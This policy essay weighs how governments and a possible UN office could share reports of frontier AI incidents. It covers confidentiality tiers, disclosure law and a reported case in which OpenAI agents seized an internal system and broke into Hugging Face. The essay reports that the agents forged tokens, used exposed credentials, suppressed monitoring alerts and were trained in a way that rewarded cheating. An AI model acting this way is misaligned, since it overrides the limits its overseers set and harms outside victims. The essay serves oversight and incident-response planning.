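These conditions would have worked badly in July if an AI body had copied them word for word. By 8 July, the latest date for a notification under the adapted health test, agents had seized a system inside OpenAI but had not yet broken into Hugging Face, so a cautious official could have concluded that none of the four conditions applied. An AI body should be able to warn governments as soon as people in other countries could act to protect themselves.

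Some governments would want tighter limits. PAHO (2023), WHO's regional office for the Americas, compiled proposed amendments, including one from Malaysia to stop WHO from passing notified information to anyone directly or indirectly involved in conflict or violence. WHO's members did not adopt it. The same worry would be stronger for AI, since armies have more use for a new hacking method than for most outbreak reports.

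The chemical weapons treaty keeps information secret by default. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the director-general judges that a leak could damage that state or the working of the treaty. The organisation can release such information only with the state's express consent or under procedures that the members' conference has approved. Guidelines from the OPCW (2008) classify confidential information as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected. Even unclassified information stays inside the organisation and its member governments until someone clears it for release.

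OPCW staff can read a confidential file only if their work requires it, and where possible the file does not identify the factory. Plans and photographs that inspectors need at only one site can stay locked up there. If a state alleges a breach, the director-general must investigate, can discipline staff and, in serious cases, can lift their legal immunity. A special commission considers breaches that involve both a state and the organisation. The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company could not expect it to pay for lost secrets.

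An AI body could use most of these rules for its most sensitive evidence. But if it applied them to every report, one government could keep a useful warning from everyone else.

Under Annex 13 of the civil aviation treaty, investigators protect much of the raw evidence but publish their conclusions. Protected records include cockpit recordings, witness statements and medical information. Prosecutors or courts can use them only if a designated national authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely damage to the current investigation and future ones. The final report includes protected material only where readers need it to understand the accident, and it omits the names of the people involved.

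A country that misses the one-year target for the final report must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. Many countries fall short of this. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, found published final reports for only 96 of the 214 accidents from 2018 to 2022. An AI body should therefore publish its summaries itself instead of relying on the country concerned to do so.

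### A scheme with four tiers

| Tier | Contents | Readers | Time limit | Who can move material to a wider tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Unrepaired flaws, agents' transcripts, witness statements, intelligence | Investigators, and whoever has to repair a flaw | Flaws: until repaired, or 90 days. Other material: review every two years | The state or company that supplied it. The reporting office, for flaws |
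| Specialist | Causes, instructions to the agents, technical traces, ways to stop the behaviour | Vetted engineers and researchers from member countries, developers and testing institutes | One year | The head of the reporting office, after consulting the state and the company |
| Government | The notification, the company's name, the risk to other countries, protective steps | All national authorities, which can warn companies at risk | 30 days | The head of the reporting office. Release is automatic after 30 days unless a review panel agrees to a delay |
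| Public | A first summary and a final report | Anyone | None | Not applicable |

Each part of a report would have its own tier, so one secret paragraph could not delay the release of the rest. The 90-day limit follows a common practice in security research, where someone who finds a flaw gives the software's maker about three months to fix it before making it public. Passwords and personal data would be exempt from the time limits and would never move to a wider tier. The health regulations similarly require states to keep information about identifiable people confidential and process it anonymously, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties* (2026).

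Governments might refuse to share intelligence even with investigators, but they could still send a warning without explaining how they knew. WHO can keep a source's identity secret when it has good reason, but readers of an anonymous warning have less to judge it by. The reporting office could at least mark such a warning as unconfirmed and ask the country concerned to check it.

A review panel of three independent experts would settle disputes about tiers. For an urgent warning, the head of the office would consult the state, as WHO does, and could send the warning the same day without waiting for the panel.

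### The Hugging Face incident, field by field

In the table's scenario, the American government told the body about OpenAI's near miss on 8 July and added to the report as events developed. The first public summary would then have been due by 7 August 2026 and the final report by July 2027.

| Field | Entry | First readers | When the public could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 5 July, with the signs from May and June added later | Governments | First summary |
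| Developer and country | OpenAI, United States | Governments | 21 July, when OpenAI named itself |
| Event | Agents in a hacking test seized an internal system, then broke into another company | Governments | First summary |
| Models | An unreleased research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol | Governments | First summary |
| Flawed software | Artifactory | JFrog and specialists | After the repair, or after 90 days |
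| Method of attack | A forged login token accepted by Artifactory, and later other flaws | JFrog and investigators | After the repair, or after 90 days |
| Technical traces | The address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and accounts the agents used | Specialists | Final report, if still useful |
| Stolen access | 14 exposed Hugging Face user credentials | Hugging Face and the account owners | The number only |
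| Victims | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and others | Governments | When the victim agrees. Hugging Face named itself on 16 July |
| Instructions | The wording of the task and the agents' computing budget | Specialists | Final report |
| Transcripts | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning | Investigators | Short quotations in the final report |
| Staff decisions | Advice on 27 June to let the test continue, and the restart on 7 July | Investigators | Final report, without employees' names |
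| Cause in training | Training rewarded some forms of cheating | Specialists | Final report |

The technical traces might have made the biggest difference. The two companies connected their cases on 20 July by comparing details that neither had made public. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among its agents' files. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. If specialists had known that address since 8 July, they might have recognised it as soon as Hugging Face shared its findings.

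An early report could also have pointed to the likely victim. OpenAI's later investigation found that agents had used six exposed Hugging Face login tokens on 26 May to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected with the July break-in. Even so, a warning that escaped agents were using accounts on its platform would have given Hugging Face a reason to look for more of them. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew about the tokens in early July, so the specialist tier might have contained nothing about them.

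OpenAI published its first account more than two weeks before the scheme would have required one. The rules should therefore leave companies and victims free to publish earlier, as long as they do not reveal an unrepaired flaw or someone else's data. In its August report, OpenAI still identified one affected service only as "Organization 1". The scheme would let a victim stay anonymous to the public, but governments would need to know its name in case its other customers were at risk.

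### Vetoes, names and deadlines

If governments could veto publication, it would be easier to persuade countries to join, because none would have to fear an embarrassing report. Some might also report more. But the United States could block most news of failures at frontier companies, and other governments would learn not to take the body's silence as evidence that nothing had gone wrong. WHO's duty to consult is a better rule for warnings. For public summaries, a government could ask the review panel to delay a particular passage for 30 days, and could ask once more if it gave new reasons. The summary would state that something was missing, much as METR's report opens with a statement about what OpenAI had removed.

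Naming companies raises a similar conflict. To protect them, the California Legislature requires the state's emergency office to produce a yearly summary with anonymous, combined information, starting in January 2027. Even the copies of individual reports that state lawmakers receive may have passages blacked out, according to CalMatters (2025).

There are so few frontier developers that leaving a company's name out of a report would do little to protect it, and could cast suspicion on innocent competitors. Air accident reports normally name the airline and the manufacturer. A reasonable rule would be to name a company once its system had harmed someone outside the company, and to publish near misses without a name unless the company agreed to be identified. Under this rule, if the near miss of 5 July had led to nothing worse, the first summary would have described a hacking test at an unnamed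 developer. Many readers would have guessed which one, but the body would not have confirmed it.

An early public summary may contain mistakes. METR's investigation overturned OpenAI's early explanation of the agents' motive, so a first summary should list what investigators still don't know. Waiting for certainty would be worse, because complicated investigations can take a year and other developers may be running similar tests in the meantime. A 30-day deadline for the first summary would let them check it against their own records.

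### Lawsuits and disclosure laws

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and others. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the attorney general cited OpenAI's own disclosures, including its discovery that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Lawyers at other AI companies will have noticed that OpenAI's disclosures became part of the case against it.

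The same lawsuit shows why courts need access to evidence. California alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it has published detailed reports and cooperated constructively.

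American law already has two compromises between encouraging candid reports and giving courts evidence. In lawsuits for damages, courts can use the National Transportation Safety Board's factual findings about an accident but not its conclusions about the cause. A 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure keeps companies' mandatory reports to the federal government out of court, but plaintiffs can still obtain logs, emails and other documents that a company did not create just for its report. Members of an AI body could likewise agree to keep reports out of court and leave the original records available. California's lawsuit could then have gone ahead, but the attorney general would have had to prove the case from OpenAI's records, its public statements and its employees' testimony.

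An international body could not impose this rule on a court in San Francisco, so each member would have to put it into national law. In the United States, only a federal statute could bind all the state courts. The law should also cover legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers out of court. OpenAI brought in outside lawyers and technical experts for its investigation, which companies often do to strengthen a claim of privilege. A company can lose the privilege by sharing a document, so it may hold back its best analysis unless the law says that reporting does not waive it.

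The same report could be released under one country's freedom of information law and withheld under another's. The United Kingdom can withhold information it received in confidence from an international organisation, but officials must weigh the public interest in releasing it. EU institutions can refuse a request if disclosure would harm international relations. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but if the state passed one to a federal agency, the federal freedom of information law would apply to that copy. A journalist could request the same report from every member and would need only one of them to release it.

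Members could agree to protect each document at the confidentiality level the body assigned, as the chemical weapons treaty requires. Before joining, they would also need to check whether their own laws would let a court overrule a promise of secrecy. A country that could not protect specialist material could still receive warnings. These rules should apply only to the report, so a member that received a company's records under its own laws, as the European Commission might, should stay free to publish them.

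### Have such rules held elsewhere?

International organisations have lost confidential information to hackers, to their own staff and to member governments. In April 2018 Dutch officials foiled an attempt to break into the OPCW's wireless network when they caught four Russian military intelligence officers near its headquarters in The Hague with hacking equipment in their car. Hackers got into dozens of United Nations servers in Geneva and Vienna in 2019, and the UN did not tell the public until journalists obtained an internal document about the breach in January 2020. ICAO confirmed in January 2025 that someone had taken about 42,000 job application records.

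Strict confidentiality rules have not stopped insiders from leaking. In 2019, internal documents from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) about the attack in Douma became public, including an engineering assessment that questioned the official findings. An OPCW inquiry concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. Their supporters said the two had exposed the suppression of dissenting evidence, which the OPCW denied. The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex gives inspectors no way to object to a published report. An AI body could reduce the temptation to leak by letting investigators attach a signed dissent to the final report.

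In internal meetings in January 2020, WHO staff complained that China was giving them too little information about the new coronavirus, while the organisation praised China in public. The Associated Press reported on recordings of those meetings that June. Diplomats also leak documents, and the IAEA's restricted reports on Iran often reach news agencies on the day member states receive them.

Inspections can also serve as cover for spying. American newspapers reported in January 1999 that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence for itself. A member government could misuse the AI body in the same way by nominating an intelligence officer as a specialist.

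These cases cannot show how often secrecy fails, because secrets that are kept don't make the news and some thefts go unnoticed. They suggest, though, that the number of readers matters. If each reader had an independent 1% chance of leaking a document, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten readers and 63% with a hundred. The third tier would include a hundred or more governments, so the body should expect anything it shares with that tier to become public within days, and should write it with that in mind. For example, a warning can tell operators to disconnect a product without explaining how to attack it.

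The sealed tier needs stronger protection, because a central store of records on unrepaired flaws and escaped agents would be an obvious target for hackers. Most of that material could stay with the developer or the national authority, just as chemical plants keep sensitive plans on site. Investigators would read it there, and the body would hold only an index and a digital fingerprint of each file, which would reveal any later change. If someone broke into the body's systems, the body would have to notify its members within the same deadlines that applied to them.

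## Are frontier AI incidents suited to UN-level reporting?

Some frontier AI incidents are suited to UN-level reporting. A UN body could add a lot to the study of harms to users that develop slowly, and it could help when someone finds a weakness in a widely used model. During a fast-moving loss of control, direct contact between the developer, the victims and their governments would do more, and the UN could at best pass on the warning. Most objections to UN reporting apply much more strongly to a body that investigates frontier laboratories than to one that relays warnings and pools reports.

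### Few members would have laboratory failures to report

In September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", as Sedensky reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). His case for a two-country system follows from the concentration of laboratories in the United States and China. At the UN, the other 191 member states would mostly receive reports of laboratory failures and have few to send. The United States and China would bear the embarrassment of reporting their failures and get little in return.

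The best argument for UN-level reporting is that AI incidents also affect countries without laboratories. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government database, and Australia had no authority over the company. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), such failures may be making AI safety a matter of collective security as well as corporate governance. US government decisions also affect foreign users. Tucker and colleagues note that in June 2026 a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days.

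The United States does not gain a reason to send reports just because other countries are affected and want them. One-sided exchanges can break down, as the sharing of bird flu samples did. In early 2007 Indonesia, where the H5N1 virus had killed dozens of people, stopped sending samples to WHO because drug companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesia did not expect to be able to afford. Governments did not settle the dispute until 2011, when they agreed that companies benefiting from the samples would contribute money and promise a share of their products.

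In AI, the countries with laboratories would be the ones asking what they got in return. Other members could offer evidence of how American and Chinese models fail or help criminals abroad, which developers have trouble seeing. That is a reasonable exchange for harms that appear after release. The objection largely holds for failures inside laboratories, because the United States could learn about most of them by requiring reports at home.

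### Details could help rivals

Trager and colleagues wanted national regulators to keep companies' information, partly because an international body could leak dangerous techniques to rival states. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe a similar difficulty in talks between the United States and China, which are taking place amid mistrust and accusations of AI theft.

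The worry is reasonable because an explanation of a failure can also help engineers build better systems. OpenAI believes that training its agents in teams helped teach them to contact one another. If that is right, a safety researcher could use the finding to prevent secret cooperation, and a competitor could use it to build agents that cooperate better.

But a warning needs much less detail. It can identify the affected product and the steps operators should take, while confidentiality tiers keep the method from most readers. The experts in Lim and Kok's article think the US and China could cooperate on shared vulnerabilities, such as those in cybersecurity. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose that the two governments also discuss weapons-related misuse and reliability failures, but leave out export controls, open-source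 policy and access to American models.

This answers the objection for warnings but not for full technical reports. An organisation with 193 members is a poor place to circulate an explanation of how a frontier model learned to cheat. A small group of specialists would be safer, even if it met under UN auspices.

### UN procedure is slower than the incidents

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the UN's climate panel takes six to seven years to complete an assessment cycle and its biodiversity counterpart takes three. The United Nations' *FAQ* describes the AI Panel as an "early-warning system", but the Panel's fastest assessment so far came ten weeks after the start of the break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents had done their damage in three days.

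Supporters of a direct line between Washington and Beijing emphasise speed. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a dedicated channel because existing ones, such as a hotline and a defence telephone link, have gaps in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. Its examples of incidents include an autonomous system malfunctioning and a non-state group stealing a frontier model. In such cases, an American official would need to reach a technically capable Chinese counterpart quickly.

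UN organisations are slow to negotiate rules and reports, but some can send warnings quickly. On 24 November 2021 South Africa reported a new coronavirus variant to WHO. Two days later WHO consulted its experts, named the variant Omicron and classified it as a variant of concern, which its staff could do without a vote of the member states.

An AI office could work at that speed if its founding text let duty staff issue warnings on their own authority. A warning two days after the near miss of 5 July would have arrived before the break-in. One issued two days after the break-in began would have arrived on its last day, too late to help Hugging Face but still useful to other possible targets. The objection holds for containing an incident but not for warning others, provided the developer or victim reports promptly.

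### Can the UN pay for it?

The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel from existing resources. At the *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* in February 2026, the journalist Sherwin Bryce-Pease asked how an organisation with no money could do that. Guterres replied that there would be many ways to find funding and that member states would meet their obligations. Asked why he was confident that the United States would pay, he said that "obligations are obligations" and that it was not a question of confidence.

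Five months later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI listed 21 people in its secretariat:

- nine from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, who handled coordination, logistics, fundraising and communications
- three from the United Nations University, who helped with editing and drafting
- nine rapporteurs from other UN bodies, including the human rights office, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union

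None had a listed job in testing models or analysing incidents. The secretariat wrote that the Panel could not have done its work without contributions, some of them in kind, from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker and colleagues complain that the Panel did not publish the amounts or any conditions, so outsiders cannot calculate what it costs to run.

The UN's general budget leaves little room for a new office. In September 2025 the UN proposed cutting resources for 2026 by 15.1% and posts by 18.8% from 2025 levels, according to *UN Revises 2026 Programme Budget Estimates, Responds to UN80 Initiative* by the research institute IISD. The General Assembly then approved a $3.45 billion budget, after late payments and worries about cash flow complicated the discussions, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*.

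The digital office had already struggled to expand. An earlier UN budget proposal included more resources for it, but the committee that advises the General Assembly on budgets recommended against ten new posts because it thought converted posts would be enough to begin with, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*.

A basic reporting office would still be cheap by UN standards. The UN's revised proposal for 2026 included 11,594 posts and a budget of $3,238.2 million, or about $280,000 per post with all other spending included. At that rate, a 20-person office would cost $5.6 million a year, less than 0.2% of the budget. This rough estimate suggests that the UN could afford a duty desk and a register if governments wanted them.

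Interpreting frontier incidents would cost far more. METR's short investigation depended on free access to OpenAI's models, and AI companies pay specialists much more than the UN does. Member states could lend experts, but the Panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The UN would therefore have to rely on a few national institutes.

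Donations would be a risky way to fill the gap. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported in a paper on fundraising that it had asked governments for larger voluntary contributions in July 2025, reduced travel and frozen a vacant post. By November 2026, its scientists were warning of a funding crunch in an open letter, according to *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026).

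Donors can also damage trust. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the AI Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. Tucker and colleagues had said in July that the lack of detail about funding was not evidence of improper influence, but they wanted pooled contributions that no donor could link to a particular piece of work. An office that held companies' confidential reports would need that protection even more than the Panel does. Compulsory contributions from member states would be better still, though the United States pays up to 22% of the UN's regular budget and could cause a large shortfall by withholding its share.

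The money argument therefore rules out a large UN investigation team for now, but not a small office that receives reports and asks others to interpret the difficult ones.

### Blame could become a diplomatic weapon

*Aware but Unwired*, a Center on International Cooperation study of the Security Council, explains why accusations about AI are hard to handle there. The Council's methods suit identifiable actors and attributable conduct, but AI can hide who is responsible. A government could therefore accuse a rival before anyone knows the source of an incident. After Hugging Face's first notice, for example, a diplomat could have blamed any country with a frontier laboratory.

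A country can be punished even for an honest report. Within two days of South Africa's report on Omicron, Britain, the United States and several European countries had announced travel restrictions on southern Africa. South African officials complained that the world was punishing their country for good science. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, and the next month China imposed tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley. China said the tariffs were a response to unfair pricing, but many Australians saw them as retaliation.

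Air accident investigators reduce this problem by looking for causes without assigning legal blame. Political disputes can continue alongside their work. In May 2025 the Council of the UN's aviation agency found that Russia had breached the civil aviation treaty when a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. Russia rejected the finding but remained a member of the agency.

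Politics also affects smaller forums. When American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute. The American side kept chip controls out of the discussion of the 2026 proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

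The reply only partly answers the objection. A UN office could send factual notices without saying who was responsible, but it could not stop governments from quoting them against each other. The danger would be greatest if diplomats debated individual incidents before investigators had finished, so the Security Council and the Global Dialogue would be bad places to receive first reports.

### The leading states refuse

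The United States opposes global governance of AI, and the Center on International Cooperation found that the Security Council's permanent members do not agree enough to create a dedicated body. The Center recommends adapting existing tools instead, for example by holding regular briefings on AI.

Technical UN agencies have often worked despite hostility between their members. In 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the World Meteorological Organization set up a global system for sharing weather observations. Washington and Moscow each hosted one of its three world centres. The two governments kept exchanging data throughout the Cold War because neither could forecast well with only its own observations.

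Governments can share weather data more easily than AI incident reports because reporting a storm does not embarrass them. A powerful member can also leave a technical agency, as the United States left WHO in January 2026. These agencies' record shows that rivals can share information when both need it, but not that the United States needs foreign reports about its own laboratories.

The American preference for a direct arrangement with China has not produced a working system quickly either. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) supports practical cooperation but notes that the two governments went more than two years without an official dialogue on AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the two leaders' September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although the White House announced an incident channel.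 On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

It is also unclear who would respond in the United States or China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has an institution with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI risks. In the United States, a voluntary process created by an executive order in June 2026 is incomplete, and several agencies are competing to lead. In China, at least eight ministries, agencies and technical networks have a stake in the subject.

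American refusal is a decisive objection to any UN system that depends on compulsory reports from American laboratories. It matters much less for reports that other countries can collect themselves. A smaller forum would not solve the underlying problem, because the American government cannot share incidents that its companies have not reported to it.

### The OECD and national institutes already do some of this

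Participants in the Royal Society's 2024 workshop suggested that strengthening existing regulators might do more good than creating a separate UN reporting structure. The OECD already has definitions and a reporting form, and the UK's AI Security Institute can test models and recognise technical failures that a general UN office would miss.

A new UN office could also make coordination worse. Oweke describes UN bodies competing for shrinking donations, fighting over mandates and lobbying governments to favour their own role. Governments deliberately spread support for the Panel across several of these bodies. If the Panel, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union each started an incident register, companies might receive three different requests about the same event.

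People who doubt the UN can point to several smaller forums:

- The planned US–China channel would connect the governments whose companies build almost all frontier models.
- The G20, where Britain wants to agree on safety standards, includes both of those governments and several large developing countries.
- The OECD could turn its public monitor and reporting form into a confidential exchange among its members.
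- The international network of government AI institutes, launched in 2024, lets specialists compare methods of testing models.
- The Frontier Model Forum gives competing AI companies a place to exchange information on threats.

None of these bodies now collects incident reports from governments around the world. They also exclude many countries whose people use AI, and an excluded government has little reason to send them reports or trust their warnings. The UN's legitimacy is useful because it can give more governments a reason to contribute and a way to complain if the office treats them unfairly, though it cannot make a warning more accurate.

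The forums need not compete. The Center on International Cooperation thinks the UN's processes might eventually bring together the work of like-minded coalitions and the US–China arrangement. A UN office could use the OECD's form and the institutes' expertise, and focus on countries that neither reaches. The objection is a good reason not to create another set of definitions or tests, but it doesn't rule out connecting the existing ones.

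### Three kinds of incident

| Kind of incident | Best place to start | What a UN body could add |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-moving loss of control | Direct contact between the developer, victims and national authorities | A warning to governments outside the smaller forums, and a comparison of lessons later |
| Weakness in a widely used model | The developer and national cybersecurity agencies | Wider distribution, especially for models that anyone can download |
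| Slow harms to users | National regulators and health services | Pooled reports that reveal patterns too small to see in one country |

During a fast-moving loss of control, the people who can stop the system work for the developer or the companies hosting it. A UN official could not have shut down OpenAI's test or changed Hugging Face's passwords. But an incident can reach countries that the people first discussing it have not thought to contact. If OpenAI had told the American government about its escaped agents, a UN notice could have prompted Australia to check its systems before anyone had worked out whether Australia was at risk. Such a notice would be useful, but it depends entirely on the developer first reporting the incident.

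A widely used model might have a flaw that lets people bypass its safeguards or make an agent reveal private data. When the model runs on its developer's computers, one repair can protect customers everywhere, and the developer mainly needs someone to report the flaw. The UN would add little beyond helping governments that cannot get the company's attention.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall or repair copies that people have already downloaded, so everyone who runs one has to hear about the problem and decide what to do. National cybersecurity agencies already send such warnings about ordinary software. A UN office could translate the warnings and pass them on to countries with weak connections to those agencies. It should usually wait until a fix or a safe workaround exists, because a notice sent so widely would soon reach attackers too.

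**Slow harms to users** are the incidents best suited to UN-level reporting. They include bad medical advice, dependence on chatbots and errors in languages that developers rarely test. A delay of several weeks matters less for these harms, and a useful report need not reveal how to build a frontier model. Most of the evidence is in the countries where people use AI, so governments could begin reporting without access to American laboratories.

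Drug safety monitoring is a precedent for international incident reporting. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, doctors in many countries prescribed thalidomide to pregnant women before anyone recognised that it caused severe birth defects. WHO began an international programme for monitoring side effects in 1968 with ten countries. National centres now send reports of suspected side effects to a shared database in Uppsala, Sweden, which holds tens of millions of reports. Analysts look for drugs and symptoms that appear together more often than they would expect from the rest of the database.

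The same method could work for AI. Suppose a database has *N* reports, of which *A* concern one chatbot and *B* concern one type of harm. If the two were unrelated, about *A* × *B* / *N* reports would mention both. With 100,000 reports, including 2,000 about the chatbot and 500 about self-harm, that is about 10 reports. If 40 mentioned both, analysts would have good reason to investigate.

A country that supplied a fiftieth of those reports would usually see one such case or none, too few for it to notice anything unusual. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI argues that no single country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. That argument is much stronger for these cases than for laboratory failures, which happen mostly in two countries.

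The calculation does not require the number of people who use the chatbot, which companies often keep private, but it cannot show how common the harm is or whether the chatbot caused it. Lonely or distressed people may be more likely to choose a particular chatbot, and a famous lawsuit may lead more families to report it. To test the suspicion, researchers would need medical records, conversations and usage data. A UN office could tell them where to look, but national regulators would have to obtain the evidence from the company.
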